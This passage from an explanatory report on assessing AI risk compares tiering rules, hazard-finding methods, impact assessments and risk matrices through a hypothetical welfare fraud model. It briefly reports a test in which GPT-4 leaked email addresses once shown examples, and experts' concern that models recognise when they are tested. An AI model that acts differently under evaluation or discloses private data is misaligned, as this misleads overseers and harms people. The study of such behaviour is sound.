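The tool also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system that scored the maximum for decision and impact, 60 points combined, and zero elsewhere would reach only 36%, or Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters other than harm to people. Questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than those about impact.

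The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it counts an unknown risk as a low one. If six of the agency's 90 points came from questions it could not yet answer, its score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the model would move to Level II without any mitigation.

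The instruction has a practical reason. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when much is unknown, and choosing the highest option for every unknown could push many ordinary projects into the upper levels. They must complete it again before the system goes into production, when they can correct the score. But a department that never compared error rates between groups would still not know the answer. Scoring unknown risks at the highest option in that final version would be safer, because a department would have to find out the answer to get a lower score.

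### Sorting by consequence and autonomy

US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework to help the regulator's examiners evaluate how banks use AI, and it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. "Super intelligence" has been the term for AI in US federal documents since an executive order of September 2026.

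Under this framework, a bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much autonomy it has, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

By the same reasoning, the benefits agency's repayment program would rank above its writing assistant. Staff can correct a bad draft before posting it, but money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. Tiers based on model size or novelty would probably reverse the order.

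Other relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action in advance from one who monitors the system and can step in. If a program sends thousands of payments an hour, monitoring may offer little protection unless the person can stop the program quickly.

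A change in permissions can change a system's tier even if the model stays the same. If the agency let its writing assistant send letters without approval, and later let it update payment records, each step would increase the damage a mistake could do. A bank may therefore reassess a system after any material change, and an inventory that records permissions would help it notice such changes.

The framework includes a tiering method and tier definitions, but the OCC calls both illustrative. Morrison Foerster point out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, and examiners must use their judgement. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but two examiners could reasonably give different weight to reversibility or oversight and reach different results. Banks may also encounter other tiers, because state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and their umbrella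 group published risk tiers for its own examiners in September, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The four rules would treat the agency's three systems quite differently. The last column applies the OCC's reasoning by analogy, because the agency is not a bank.

| System | EU AI Act | US high-impact test | Canadian questionnaire | OCC reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
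| Fraud model | High-risk | High-impact | Level III at 90 points, or Level II with enough mitigation | High, because a flag stops income without review |
| Repayment program | Outside the Act, since it only follows human-written rules | Outside the memorandum, for the same reason | Depends on whether it helps make an administrative decision, then on the score | Potentially high, because it can move money |
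| Writing assistant | Not high-risk if it only helps with wording | Not high-impact if it plays no real part in decisions | Probably out of scope on the same condition | Low while staff check every letter |

### Who assigns the tier

In all four cases, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system usually makes the first classification. It knows the system best, but it also has a reason to prefer the lower tier, which means less work and an earlier launch. This can affect the result even when everyone is honest, because a team that believes in its project may overestimate how reversible a harm is or how thorough a caseworker's review is.

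Canada's experience suggests that assessors' skill matters as well as their motives. In 2024, Kaye interviewed the officials who run the country's tool for *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. They said that IT departments had often completed the early assessments, and one official, Benoit Deshaies, suggested that technical staff without a background in law or social impacts might be poorly equipped to do so. Deshaies thought that quality had improved over five years but was still uneven, and that departments that chose to work with the central team produced stronger assessments. These officials are responsible for the tool, so their views are not independent evidence that it works, but their admission of uneven quality is credible.

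Publishing assessments provides some check on self-scoring, because outsiders can see a department's answers and question implausible ones. Canadian departments must publish their final results, and by August 2024 they had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department, which uses automated tools to sort some applications. Outsiders have more trouble spotting a system that was never assessed, which is another reason to publish the inventory.

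A second person inside the organisation could also check the tier before work begins. The US memorandum requires an independent reviewer within the agency, but only in the impact assessment for a system already classed as high-impact, so the reviewer cannot catch a system that someone wrongly left out of that category. Reviewing a random sample of low-tier systems could find such mistakes with fairly little effort.

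### The case for simple rules

Any rule that sorts systems quickly will misplace some of them. A more thorough method would have to examine each system's errors, users and effects, which is most of the work of a full assessment, so the organisation would lose the time tiering was meant to save. A short list or questionnaire takes little effort, and staff can apply it before they have spent much on the project.

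Simple rules also make decisions more consistent. Two Canadian departments that give the same answers get the same level, even if one has a persuasive director or an urgent deadline. Anyone can repeat the calculation and find flaws such as the jump between 61 and 62 mitigation points, whereas a similar flaw in an examiner's private judgement could go unnoticed for years.

Canada could keep these advantages while making the deduction grow with mitigation, up to the same 15%. The agency's model would then score 46.9% with 61 mitigation points and 46.8% with 62, so a single point would hardly matter. Projects near the border between two levels would still face a jump in requirements, but the deduction would no longer add a jump in the score.

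A minimum tier for severe harms would deal with offsetting scores. For example, Canada could place any system that can cut off a person's income in at least Level III, whatever its total score. Some harmless systems would get more scrutiny than they needed, and the departments running them would complain, with some justification. But the fraud model would stay in Level III whether it had 62 mitigation points or all 77, and a person would have to make the decision before an applicant lost six weeks' income.

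## Finding out what could go wrong

Once an organisation has assigned a system to a tier, its assessors have to list the hazards. If they miss one, nobody estimates or mitigates it later in the assessment.

Suppose the benefits agency now plans to have a caseworker review each flag, and to stop payment only if the caseworker confirms it. The review brings its own hazards, because caseworkers may stop questioning the flags and honest applicants who lose their payments may give up on appealing. Neither problem involves a software fault, and some of the usual methods would probably miss both.

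### Checklists

A checklist is the easiest place to start. Assessors go through a published list of AI risks and write down how each one could arise in their system, or why it could not.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which they suggest using as a checklist in design reviews. The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 20, so a team that relies on a single framework will probably miss whole categories of risk. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. Slattery and colleagues have also not formally tested whether independent users would classify a new risk in the same way.

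*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's list of risks, groups them by whether they arise in the input, during inference (when the model processes a request), in the output, or outside the technology. IBM has since added a group for agents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The grouping suits a project team, which could review the input risks while it gathers past cases. But IBM compiled the atlas mainly for generative AI, so it would probably help the agency more with its writing assistant than with its fraud model.

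In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) list 70 risks that the auditing company Eticas drew from its own work. They split a risk in two wherever testing it would take two different methods. They also separate each risk from the mechanisms through which it appears, and criticise the MIT-led repository for listing "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" as if they were the same kind of thing. This distinction helps the agency see that past cases that over-represent one type of household are a cause, and that a higher false-positive rate for those households is the harm. A team that lists both has found one problem, and it needs to measure the harm as well as correct the data.

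An agency that used either public list alone could easily overlook one of its two new hazards. Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for overreliance, which would cover caseworkers who trust flags too readily, but none of their 24 subdomains deals specifically with appeals. Eticas lists redress under governance, but it has published only 32 of its 70 risks, and overreliance belongs to a category it is still developing.

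A weak test can lead a team to dismiss a risk even after listing it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model email addresses and then tried to make it reveal them. It revealed none when they gave it no example of a disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. A team that ran only the first test might have dismissed the privacy risk.

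### Records of past incidents

Assessors can also look for failures in systems that do a similar job, work out what caused each one, and check whether their own project has the same weakness. They can draw on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, audit reports, and complaints their own organisation has received.

The agency would find Amsterdam's Smart Check and perhaps HMRC's child benefit case. HMRC removed the payroll check, which would be a good reason for the agency to ask which existing checks it is about to remove in its own project.

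Incident records are more concrete than a checklist, but they over-represent harms that somebody noticed and reported. Public databases draw heavily on press coverage, and applicants who quietly give up on an appeal rarely make the news. The records also don't show how many similar systems ran without trouble, so assessors can use them to learn that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

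### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method that the US military adopted in the 1940s. Analysts divide a system into parts, or a process into steps, and list the ways each could fail. They then look for each failure's effect and cause, and note any check that would catch it. Finally, they rank the failures, usually by scoring how severe, frequent and hard to detect each one is.

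Here are a few lines from an analysis the agency might make:

| Part | Possible failure | Effect on an honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data feed | It delivers last month's records | Someone who has just lost a job still appears to be earning, and the model flags the application |
| Model | It treats a blank answer as zero | Skipping an optional question makes an application look suspicious |
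| Payment system | It does not restart payment after a successful appeal | The applicant wins but still gets no money |
| Letter system | It uses an old address | The applicant does not learn why payment stopped or how to appeal |

These faults are mundane and plausible, and the agency could fix most of them cheaply. FMEA's strength is that it makes the team consider every part, including dull ones such as the letter system.

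It works less well for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. The fraud model is performing as its builders expected when it wrongly flags 4,950 honest people. Analysts also normally consider one failure at a time, so they can miss problems that arise from several parts together. They could include the caseworker as a step in the process and record the failure as "confirms a flag wrongly", but that describes an occasional slip and would not explain why a whole office might gradually stop questioning the model.

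### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the idea that accidents often result from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. Analysts look at who or what controls each action and what information they get back. There are four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. For the agency, one loss is an honest applicant going without money, and the condition is a stopped payment to someone who is eligible.
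2. Draw the control structure. Managers set caseworkers' targets, the model supplies flags, caseworkers stop or release payments, and appeal results go back to the managers.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Here, a caseworker might stop an honest person's payment, or release it too late to save a tenancy.
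4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through missing or misleading information.

The agency would probably find its new hazards in the fourth step. Its caseworkers would have 5,750 flags to review each year, or about 23 every working day. If they can confirm a flag with one click but have to write a justification to overrule it, and managers count how many cases each caseworker closes, confirming is the easier choice. A caseworker who confirms a flag wrongly finds out only if the applicant appeals and wins, and someone who has gone weeks without income may not have the energy to appeal.

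Suppose caseworkers confirm all 800 fraudulent cases and also wrongly confirm 1,000 of the 4,950 honest ones. They stop 1,800 payments, about 56% of them by mistake. If only 100 of the honest applicants appeal and win, the agency will record 100 errors in 1,800 decisions, or less than 6%. Managers may conclude that the review is working well and allow less time for it. If the agency later trains a new model on these records, the other 900 honest applicants will count as proven frauds.

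Every part of this system has worked as designed, so an FMEA could easily miss the problem. STPA can also uncover component faults, but only if analysts think of them while building their scenarios. They might never consider how the model handles a blank answer, which an FMEA would directly prompt them to check.

STPA also depends heavily on the diagram. If the analysts leave out appeals, they will not notice that caseworkers are getting misleading feedback. The method takes time and some skill, and it can produce a long list of scenarios without showing which are likely. If the agency could use only one of the two methods, STPA looks like the better choice, because the most serious harms here depend on what people do with a flag. FMEA would suit the repayment program better, since a fault there can send money directly to the wrong account.

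### Asking the people affected

Both methods rely on what the analysts know about the system, and the agency's analysts have probably never lived on its benefits. Applicants and welfare advisers could tell them that the appeal form requires documents a homeless person does not have, or that people read a letter about a "review" as an accusation of fraud. For this to help, the agency would have to consult them before it finalises the design, include people who did not appeal as well as those who did, and record what it changed as a result.

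US environmental law shows how consultation can work on a large scale. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes how the law required agencies to respond to every public comment on an environmental impact statement, which opened up decisions that officials had previously made among themselves. This requirement also created a lot of work, with one project in 2020 drawing about 59,000 comments. The statements still often justified projects instead of holding anyone to account for their effects.

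Consultation can also miss people and faults. The people easiest to reach are often those with the most time and confidence, and applicants cannot report faults that are hidden from them. Someone whose payment stops, for example, cannot know that the payroll feed was a month out of date.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment brings these findings together in one document. Three important models for these assessments come from the EU, the international standards bodies and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

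The EU AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some deployers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

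- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of information from the provider
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The benefits agency would have to do this because it is a public body. The last two items should lead the agency to think about caseworkers and appeals, but it could describe both procedures accurately without asking whether they work. The article does not require it to consult applicants. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment if it considers that the details have changed. If its data protection assessment already covers some of these points, the new assessment adds to it.

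Many private uses fall outside the duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists employment management, private education and commercial biometrics among the high-risk uses that don't require an assessment, even though they can affect equality just as much as those that do. An employer could therefore use AI to decide whom to promote without having to write an assessment.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026, and deployers will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also recruiting deployers to try the template on their own systems. The trial could be more informative than the comments because it may show which questions lead people to discover something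 new.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, with one questionnaire for them and another for their reviewers, though it is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four levels, and does not average the ratings across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program that also rates each affected right separately, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

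Deployers may be able to identify a risk but do little about it. One participant in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of professionals who carry out these assessments, pointed to a "power imbalance" with the larger companies that supply AI systems. Another thought that assessing fundamental rights could mean intruding on a different team's work. An agency might see that a model it bought needs lower error rates for one group but be unable to make the supplier retrain it. Writing that requirement into the contract would put the agency in a stronger position.

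ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO/IEC say it covers how and when to assess effects on individuals and society, how to document the results, and how to connect the assessment to wider risk management. It recommends documenting the system and its uses, the data and model, the setting, the people concerned, the foreseeable benefits and harms, and the measures taken in response. An organisation seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could use it to do the impact assessment that clause 6.1.4 requires.

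The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The organisation's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 to support its treaty on AI. The method is not binding, and countries that join the treaty can meet their risk management duties in other ways. It has four parts. Assessors analyse the context to decide whether the system needs a closer look, engage with the people it could affect, assess the risks and impacts, and draw up a mitigation plan that includes remedies for those harmed. Because engagement is a separate part of the method, HUDERIA would give the agency a clearer prompt to speak to applicants than Article 27 does.

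### How forms shape what people notice

An assessment form can direct attention towards some harms and away from others. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested this with 38 students in a university course on AI and society. They worked in teams of three or four, and each student played a machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team considered an imagined video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants, and filled in one of three real forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The students answered questions about the product before and after the exercise, which took place in one 80-minute class.

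Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Every team filled in a form, so it is hard to tell whether the form caused these changes or whether an hour's discussion without one might have had a similar effect. The researchers ran no tests of statistical significance.

The differences between the forms are more convincing. Five students added stereotyping to their top concerns after using Microsoft's form, and nobody did after using the other two. Several who used the CIO Council's form raised the effects on children, which only that form covered explicitly. Some students also considered people who would never use the product, such as workers who might lose their jobs. None had listed such effects beforehand.

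If the same thing happens in real organisations, the people who write a form have a lot of influence over which hazards assessors find. An assessor asked how often caseworkers overrule the model might find the agency's problem, but could miss it if the form only had a box marked "human oversight in place". One student complained that the Canadian form checked whether a procedure existed without specifying what it should contain. Others found the questions vague, lacked the legal knowledge to answer them, or knew too little about the product so early on. Johnson and Heidari caution that students lack practitioners' expertise and that the study cannot replace tests in real organisations.

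Bagehorn and colleagues describe open-source tools that use a language model to pick out the risks most relevant to a proposed use and help staff answer compliance questionnaires. The tools could save time and might suggest harms that a small team would not consider. But the researchers do not report testing whether the tools find more real hazards than people do unaided, and a model that selects from existing lists could miss the same hazards those lists leave out. Staff who just approve the model's answers may also think less about the system than the students did, much like caseworkers who approve every flag. A useful trial would give similar projects to teams with and without the tools, then compare their lists with the problems that emerged after launch.

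## Estimating risks and deciding what is acceptable

Once the benefits agency has listed the hazards, it has to decide which ones to deal with first and whether its fraud model is safe enough to launch. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely and how serious each harm is, and a rule for how much risk is acceptable. Many organisations make the estimate with a coloured grid, but an organisation that has measured its error rates can usually get a better estimate by using them to calculate the risk.

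### The risk matrix

A risk matrix has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. Assessors should set the labels before they place any risk in the matrix. They then rate each risk for likelihood and severity and read the label off the matching cell.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses frequency and severity scales adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The frequency scale has six levels, each about ten times the one below, from roughly one in a million to more than one in ten. The severity scale has five levels, from an injury that needs little or no treatment up to death, multiple permanent injuries or an impact on many patients.

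Assessors at the agency would struggle to apply that top level consistently. One could rate six weeks without income as a medium harm because the agency later repays the money. Another could rate it very high because it happens to thousands of people, although the frequency scale already covers the number of people affected. The international standard on risk assessment techniques acknowledges that ratings vary a lot between raters. It also warns that users cannot add risks up, for example by counting several low risks as a medium one.

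In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices have a deeper problem, because they can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the agency's grid has only two levels on each axis, with likelihood counted as high from 10% and severity from eight weeks without income. A risk is low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high and high if both are high. The agency rates wrongful flags and also a software fault that closes one in every 1,000 honest applicants' claims for 26 weeks.

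| | Wrongful flag | Wrongly closed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for an honest applicant | 5% (low) | 0.1% (low) |
| Time without income | 6 weeks (low) | 26 weeks (high) |
| **Matrix rating** | **Low** | **Medium** |
| Honest people affected a year | 4,950 | 99 |
| Weeks of missed payments a year | 29,700 | 2,574 |

The agency would deal with closed claims first, although applicants lose more than 11 times as many weeks to wrongful flags. That order is justified only if a week lost to a closed claim is more than 11 times as bad as a week lost to a flag. Closed claims cause a long gap in income, which is probably worse week for week, but hardly by that much.

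Cox's example shows that such errors can be systematic. It assumes that frequency equals a constant minus severity, so more severe risks are less frequent. This is realistic, because organisations have usually worked hardest to make their worst accidents rare. If the constant is 0.75 and the border between low and high is 0.5 on both axes, a risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, while one with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium. Yet multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.14 for the low risk and only 0.035 for the medium one. Under these assumptions, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so an organisation would do better to rank them at random.

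Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the risks the matrix rated medium were all larger than those it rated low. But the matrix was so coarse that risks within the low category differed a thousandfold. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added four hypothetical hazards, calculated from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that organisations should keep the matrix and use it to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

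Practitioners defend risk matrices for the discussion they prompt, which Talbot (2018) thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a good argument for holding a risk workshop, but a weaker one for trusting the resulting rating. Talbot also objects that critics have studied poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had checked whether matrices improve decisions, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes the dispute as still unresolved.

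A better-designed matrix helps. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers that the colours match a numerical ranking only if the matrix follows certain principles. If each band on both axes were ten times the one below, the agency's two risks would probably get the same colour, which is still wrong but better than ranking them in reverse order. A matrix seems good enough for a first sort of a long list of hazards when nobody has any data, but the agency has data on wrongful flags.

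### The estimate in numbers

The usual numerical measure of risk is expected harm. Assessors multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do, then add up the results:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome and L is the loss if it happens. An honest applicant has a 5% chance of losing six weeks' payments and a 95% chance of losing nothing, so the expected loss is 0.3 weeks' payments, or about two days' worth.

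Most honest applicants lose nothing, but 4,950 go six weeks without income, which some of them cannot get through. A director who saw only the average loss of two days might think the harm trivial. An estimate should therefore report the number of people affected and what happens to each of them, as well as the average.

The average also does not show differences between groups. Suppose the agency's tests show that 20% of honest applicants belong to a group with a false-positive rate of 9%, while the rate for everyone else is 4%. These figures replace the rough ones used earlier.

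| | Honest applicants | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Weeks of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 19,800 | 9% | 1,782 | 10,692 |
| Everyone else | 79,200 | 4% | 3,168 | 19,008 |
| **All** | **99,000** | **5%** | **4,950** | **29,700** |

The total number of wrongful flags and the overall rate are the same as before, but one group, making up a fifth of honest applicants, now receives 36% of those flags. Honest applicants in this group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those outside it.

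The gap can widen if the harm is more severe for the group. Suppose 5% of people in the group would lose their home after six weeks without income, because few of them have savings, compared with 2% of everyone else. About 89 people in the group and about 63 others would then lose their homes because of the flags, so the group would suffer 58% of the worst harm.

An estimate based only on averages would be too low. On average, 2.6% of honest applicants would lose their home if their payments stopped, and 2.6% of 4,950 is about 129 people. The true figure is 152, because the people most likely to be flagged are also the people a flag would harm most.

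The same method gives the residual risk. If caseworkers review the flags and wrongly confirm 1,000 of them, as assumed earlier, missed payments fall from 29,700 weeks to 6,000. If they make mistakes equally often in both groups, 360 of those 1,000 people belong to the group. The chance of losing payments drops to 1.8% for people in the group and 0.8% for everyone else. The review removes about four-fifths of the harm, but people in the group remain 2.25 times as likely as everyone else to lose payments.

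### Where the likelihoods come from

Testing is the easiest way to estimate likelihoods for a model like this one, but the precision of the estimates depends on the number of cases. If the agency tests 400 honest applications from the group and the model flags 36, the measured rate is 9%, and the true rate probably lies between 6% and 12%. For a smaller group with only 50 test cases and four flags, the range is about 3% to 19%. If the agency finds no clear difference for a group that small, the result is little evidence that there is none.

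Test results for large language models, such as the one behind the agency's writing assistant, are harder to turn into likelihoods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, treats standard benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how often it would lead to harm. Participants also worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that developers can tune a model to the test. The study covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not algorithmic bias, though it suggests that some of the same problems may arise there.

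A pilot gives more realistic figures because it includes real caseworkers and current applications. But to learn the error rates, the agency has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of all applications. If it looks only at flagged cases, it cannot find out how much fraud the model missed.

Incident records are another source. Caseworkers at the agency wrongly stopped payments to 1,000 people, but only 100 of them appealed and won, so an estimate based on successful appeals would be a tenth of the true figure. Jackson and colleagues describe similar gaps in public records of AI incidents, where reports of the damage vary widely between sources and it is often unclear how much AI contributed.

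The agency may have to ask experts to estimate some quantities, such as the share of people who would lose their home, and experts can be badly wrong too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. An official who has just read about Amsterdam's welfare model might overestimate the risk of bias and overlook the risk from an out-of-date payroll feed.

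Bayesian methods combine expert judgement with data. Suppose a welfare adviser expects the group's false-positive rate to be 6%, and the agency gives this opinion the same weight as 100 test cases. Adding the six expected false positives to the 36 found in 400 actual cases gives 42 in 500, or 8.4%. If the opinion had the weight of 1,000 cases, the estimate would be 6.9%. The assessment should state the weight because it is also a judgement.

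### Probabilistic models

Larger risk models combine such estimates. In one method that Jackson and colleagues review, analysts choose a scenario and estimate how often someone starts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. They express each estimate as a range, then draw random values from these ranges thousands of times to calculate a range for the total risk.

Most current models treat these estimates as independent of each other, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. In the agency's count of lost homes, that assumption gave 129 when the answer was 152. Accounting for the connections quickly becomes laborious, because five estimates have ten possible pairs and ten estimates have 45.

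A Bayesian network handles this by mapping which factors influence which. But a standard network cannot contain loops, such as the one between misleading appeal figures and hastier reviews at the agency. An analyst would have to extend the network to represent that loop, perhaps by modelling each month separately.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes estimating risk continuously while a system runs. The method predicts how the AI system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and infers whether the data, the hardware or the AI model is the most likely source of trouble. Each of these components has a risk budget, and when one exceeds its budget, CENTRY changes how the system uses it.

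In one example, CENTRY monitors an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that two drugs need no special review. The surprise score is the negative natural logarithm of the remaining 4%, or 3.22, which is above the alert level of 2.50. CENTRY then estimates the probability of a raised data risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. It disables a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives another confident answer. The predicted data risk falls to 0.02.

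Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration. They have not yet tested CENTRY on a large AI system or a benchmark dataset, so the evidence for it consists of mathematical proofs, which hold only under stated assumptions, such as well-calibrated estimates and interventions that work. CENTRY also does not break risk down by demographic group. If the fraud model had wrongly flagged 9% of the group since its first day, that would be its normal behaviour and would cause no surprise. CENTRY could still rate the risk as high, but only if it had learned from other evidence that this pattern was harmful. For now, the agency would learn more from a table of error rates by group.

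### What NIST's testing draft adds

An organisation can measure something precisely and still learn nothing that helps it decide. The draft method in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is meant to prevent this by starting from the organisation's objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. The agency might apply them like this:

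1. **Articulate and organize.** The agency decides what it needs to know, such as how many honest people will lose payments and whether the risk differs between groups.
2. **Define and construct.** It designs tests that can answer those questions. One might run the model on fully investigated cases, and another might have caseworkers review a mixture of right and wrong flags.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and records the error rates for the model and the caseworkers.
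4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the launch and what they leave open.

A software team could easily leave out the second test because it measures people. NIST recommends several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions, and warns that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. If the agency judged its data team only on the overall false-positive rate, the team could meet the target by improving results for the majority while the group's rate stayed at 9%.

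Marks considers the draft's flexibility a strength and sensibly advises managers to ask what an evaluation did not test, but a careless organisation could still choose easy questions. NIST is also preparing a proposed standard on testing. It was only a draft outline at the end of July, and it will not focus on specific methods either.

### Rare harms and new capabilities

Testing works best for harms that happen often. If a harm never occurs in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the agency checks 1,000 letters from its writing assistant and none reveals another applicant's details. The true rate could still be 0.3%, which is 300 letters a year if the agency sends 100,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the agency would need to check about three million letters, or 30 years' worth, and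 find no leaks.

Expected harm is a poor guide when the probability is very uncertain. For example, a breach might expose all 100,000 applicants, and experts might put its annual probability somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The expected number of people exposed would then be between 1 and 100 a year. Neither figure is a possible outcome, because the breach would expose either everyone or no one.

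Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, since they had hardly any reactor disasters to count. In a 1975 US study, they estimated the probability of a disaster by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, such as a faulty valve. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is harder with general-purpose AI because a language model can be used for an almost unlimited range of tasks, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. A model's abilities can also change suddenly with a new version, and the harm depends on who uses it and where. If the writing assistant's supplier replaced the underlying model, the agency's 1,000 clean letters would be little evidence of how the next 1,000 would turn out.

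New capabilities have no track record from which to estimate risk. To estimate how much a model helps attackers, for example, researchers need to know what attackers achieve without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect that comparison to become harder as AI spreads into ordinary work. Partly for such reasons, developers of the most advanced models often tie their safeguards to capability thresholds rather than estimated harm. Another method that Jackson and colleagues review estimates risk in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. For a rare harm, this is more honest than giving a single precise figure.

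### Ways of setting the limit

Once an organisation has estimated the residual risk, it needs a rule for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Four rules are common, and they can lead to different decisions about the same system.

**Absolute limits.** Some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties banning chemical weapons and landmines, and the EU AI Act applies it to the few uses it prohibits. An organisation can also set a numerical limit. If the agency allows wrongful stops for at most 1% of honest applicants, the limit is 990 people, and the reviewed system, with 1,000, exceeds it by ten. If the 1% limit applied to each group separately, wrongful stops in the group would have to fall from 360 to 198, a much larger reduction than the ten needed to meet the overall limit.

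**Comparison with the existing process.** A new system may be acceptable if it does less harm than the one it replaces. Suppose the agency's old manual checks wrongly stopped 1,500 payments a year, spread evenly, so that 300 of them were to people in the group. The reviewed model reduces the total to 1,000, but the number for the group rises from 300 to 360. This rule is also easy to meet if the old process was bad.

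British safety law often requires employers to reduce a risk until it is **as low as reasonably practicable**. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can stop only when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a second caseworker could check all 1,800 confirmed flags for €50 each, and would spare 600 honest people without releasing any fraudulent payments. That costs €150 per person to protect six weeks' income, worth perhaps €600, so the agency should do it even if it has already met its 1% limit. A third check of the remaining 1,200 cases might spare only ten more people, at €6,000 each. The agency could reasonably refuse, though an applicant facing eviction might disagree.

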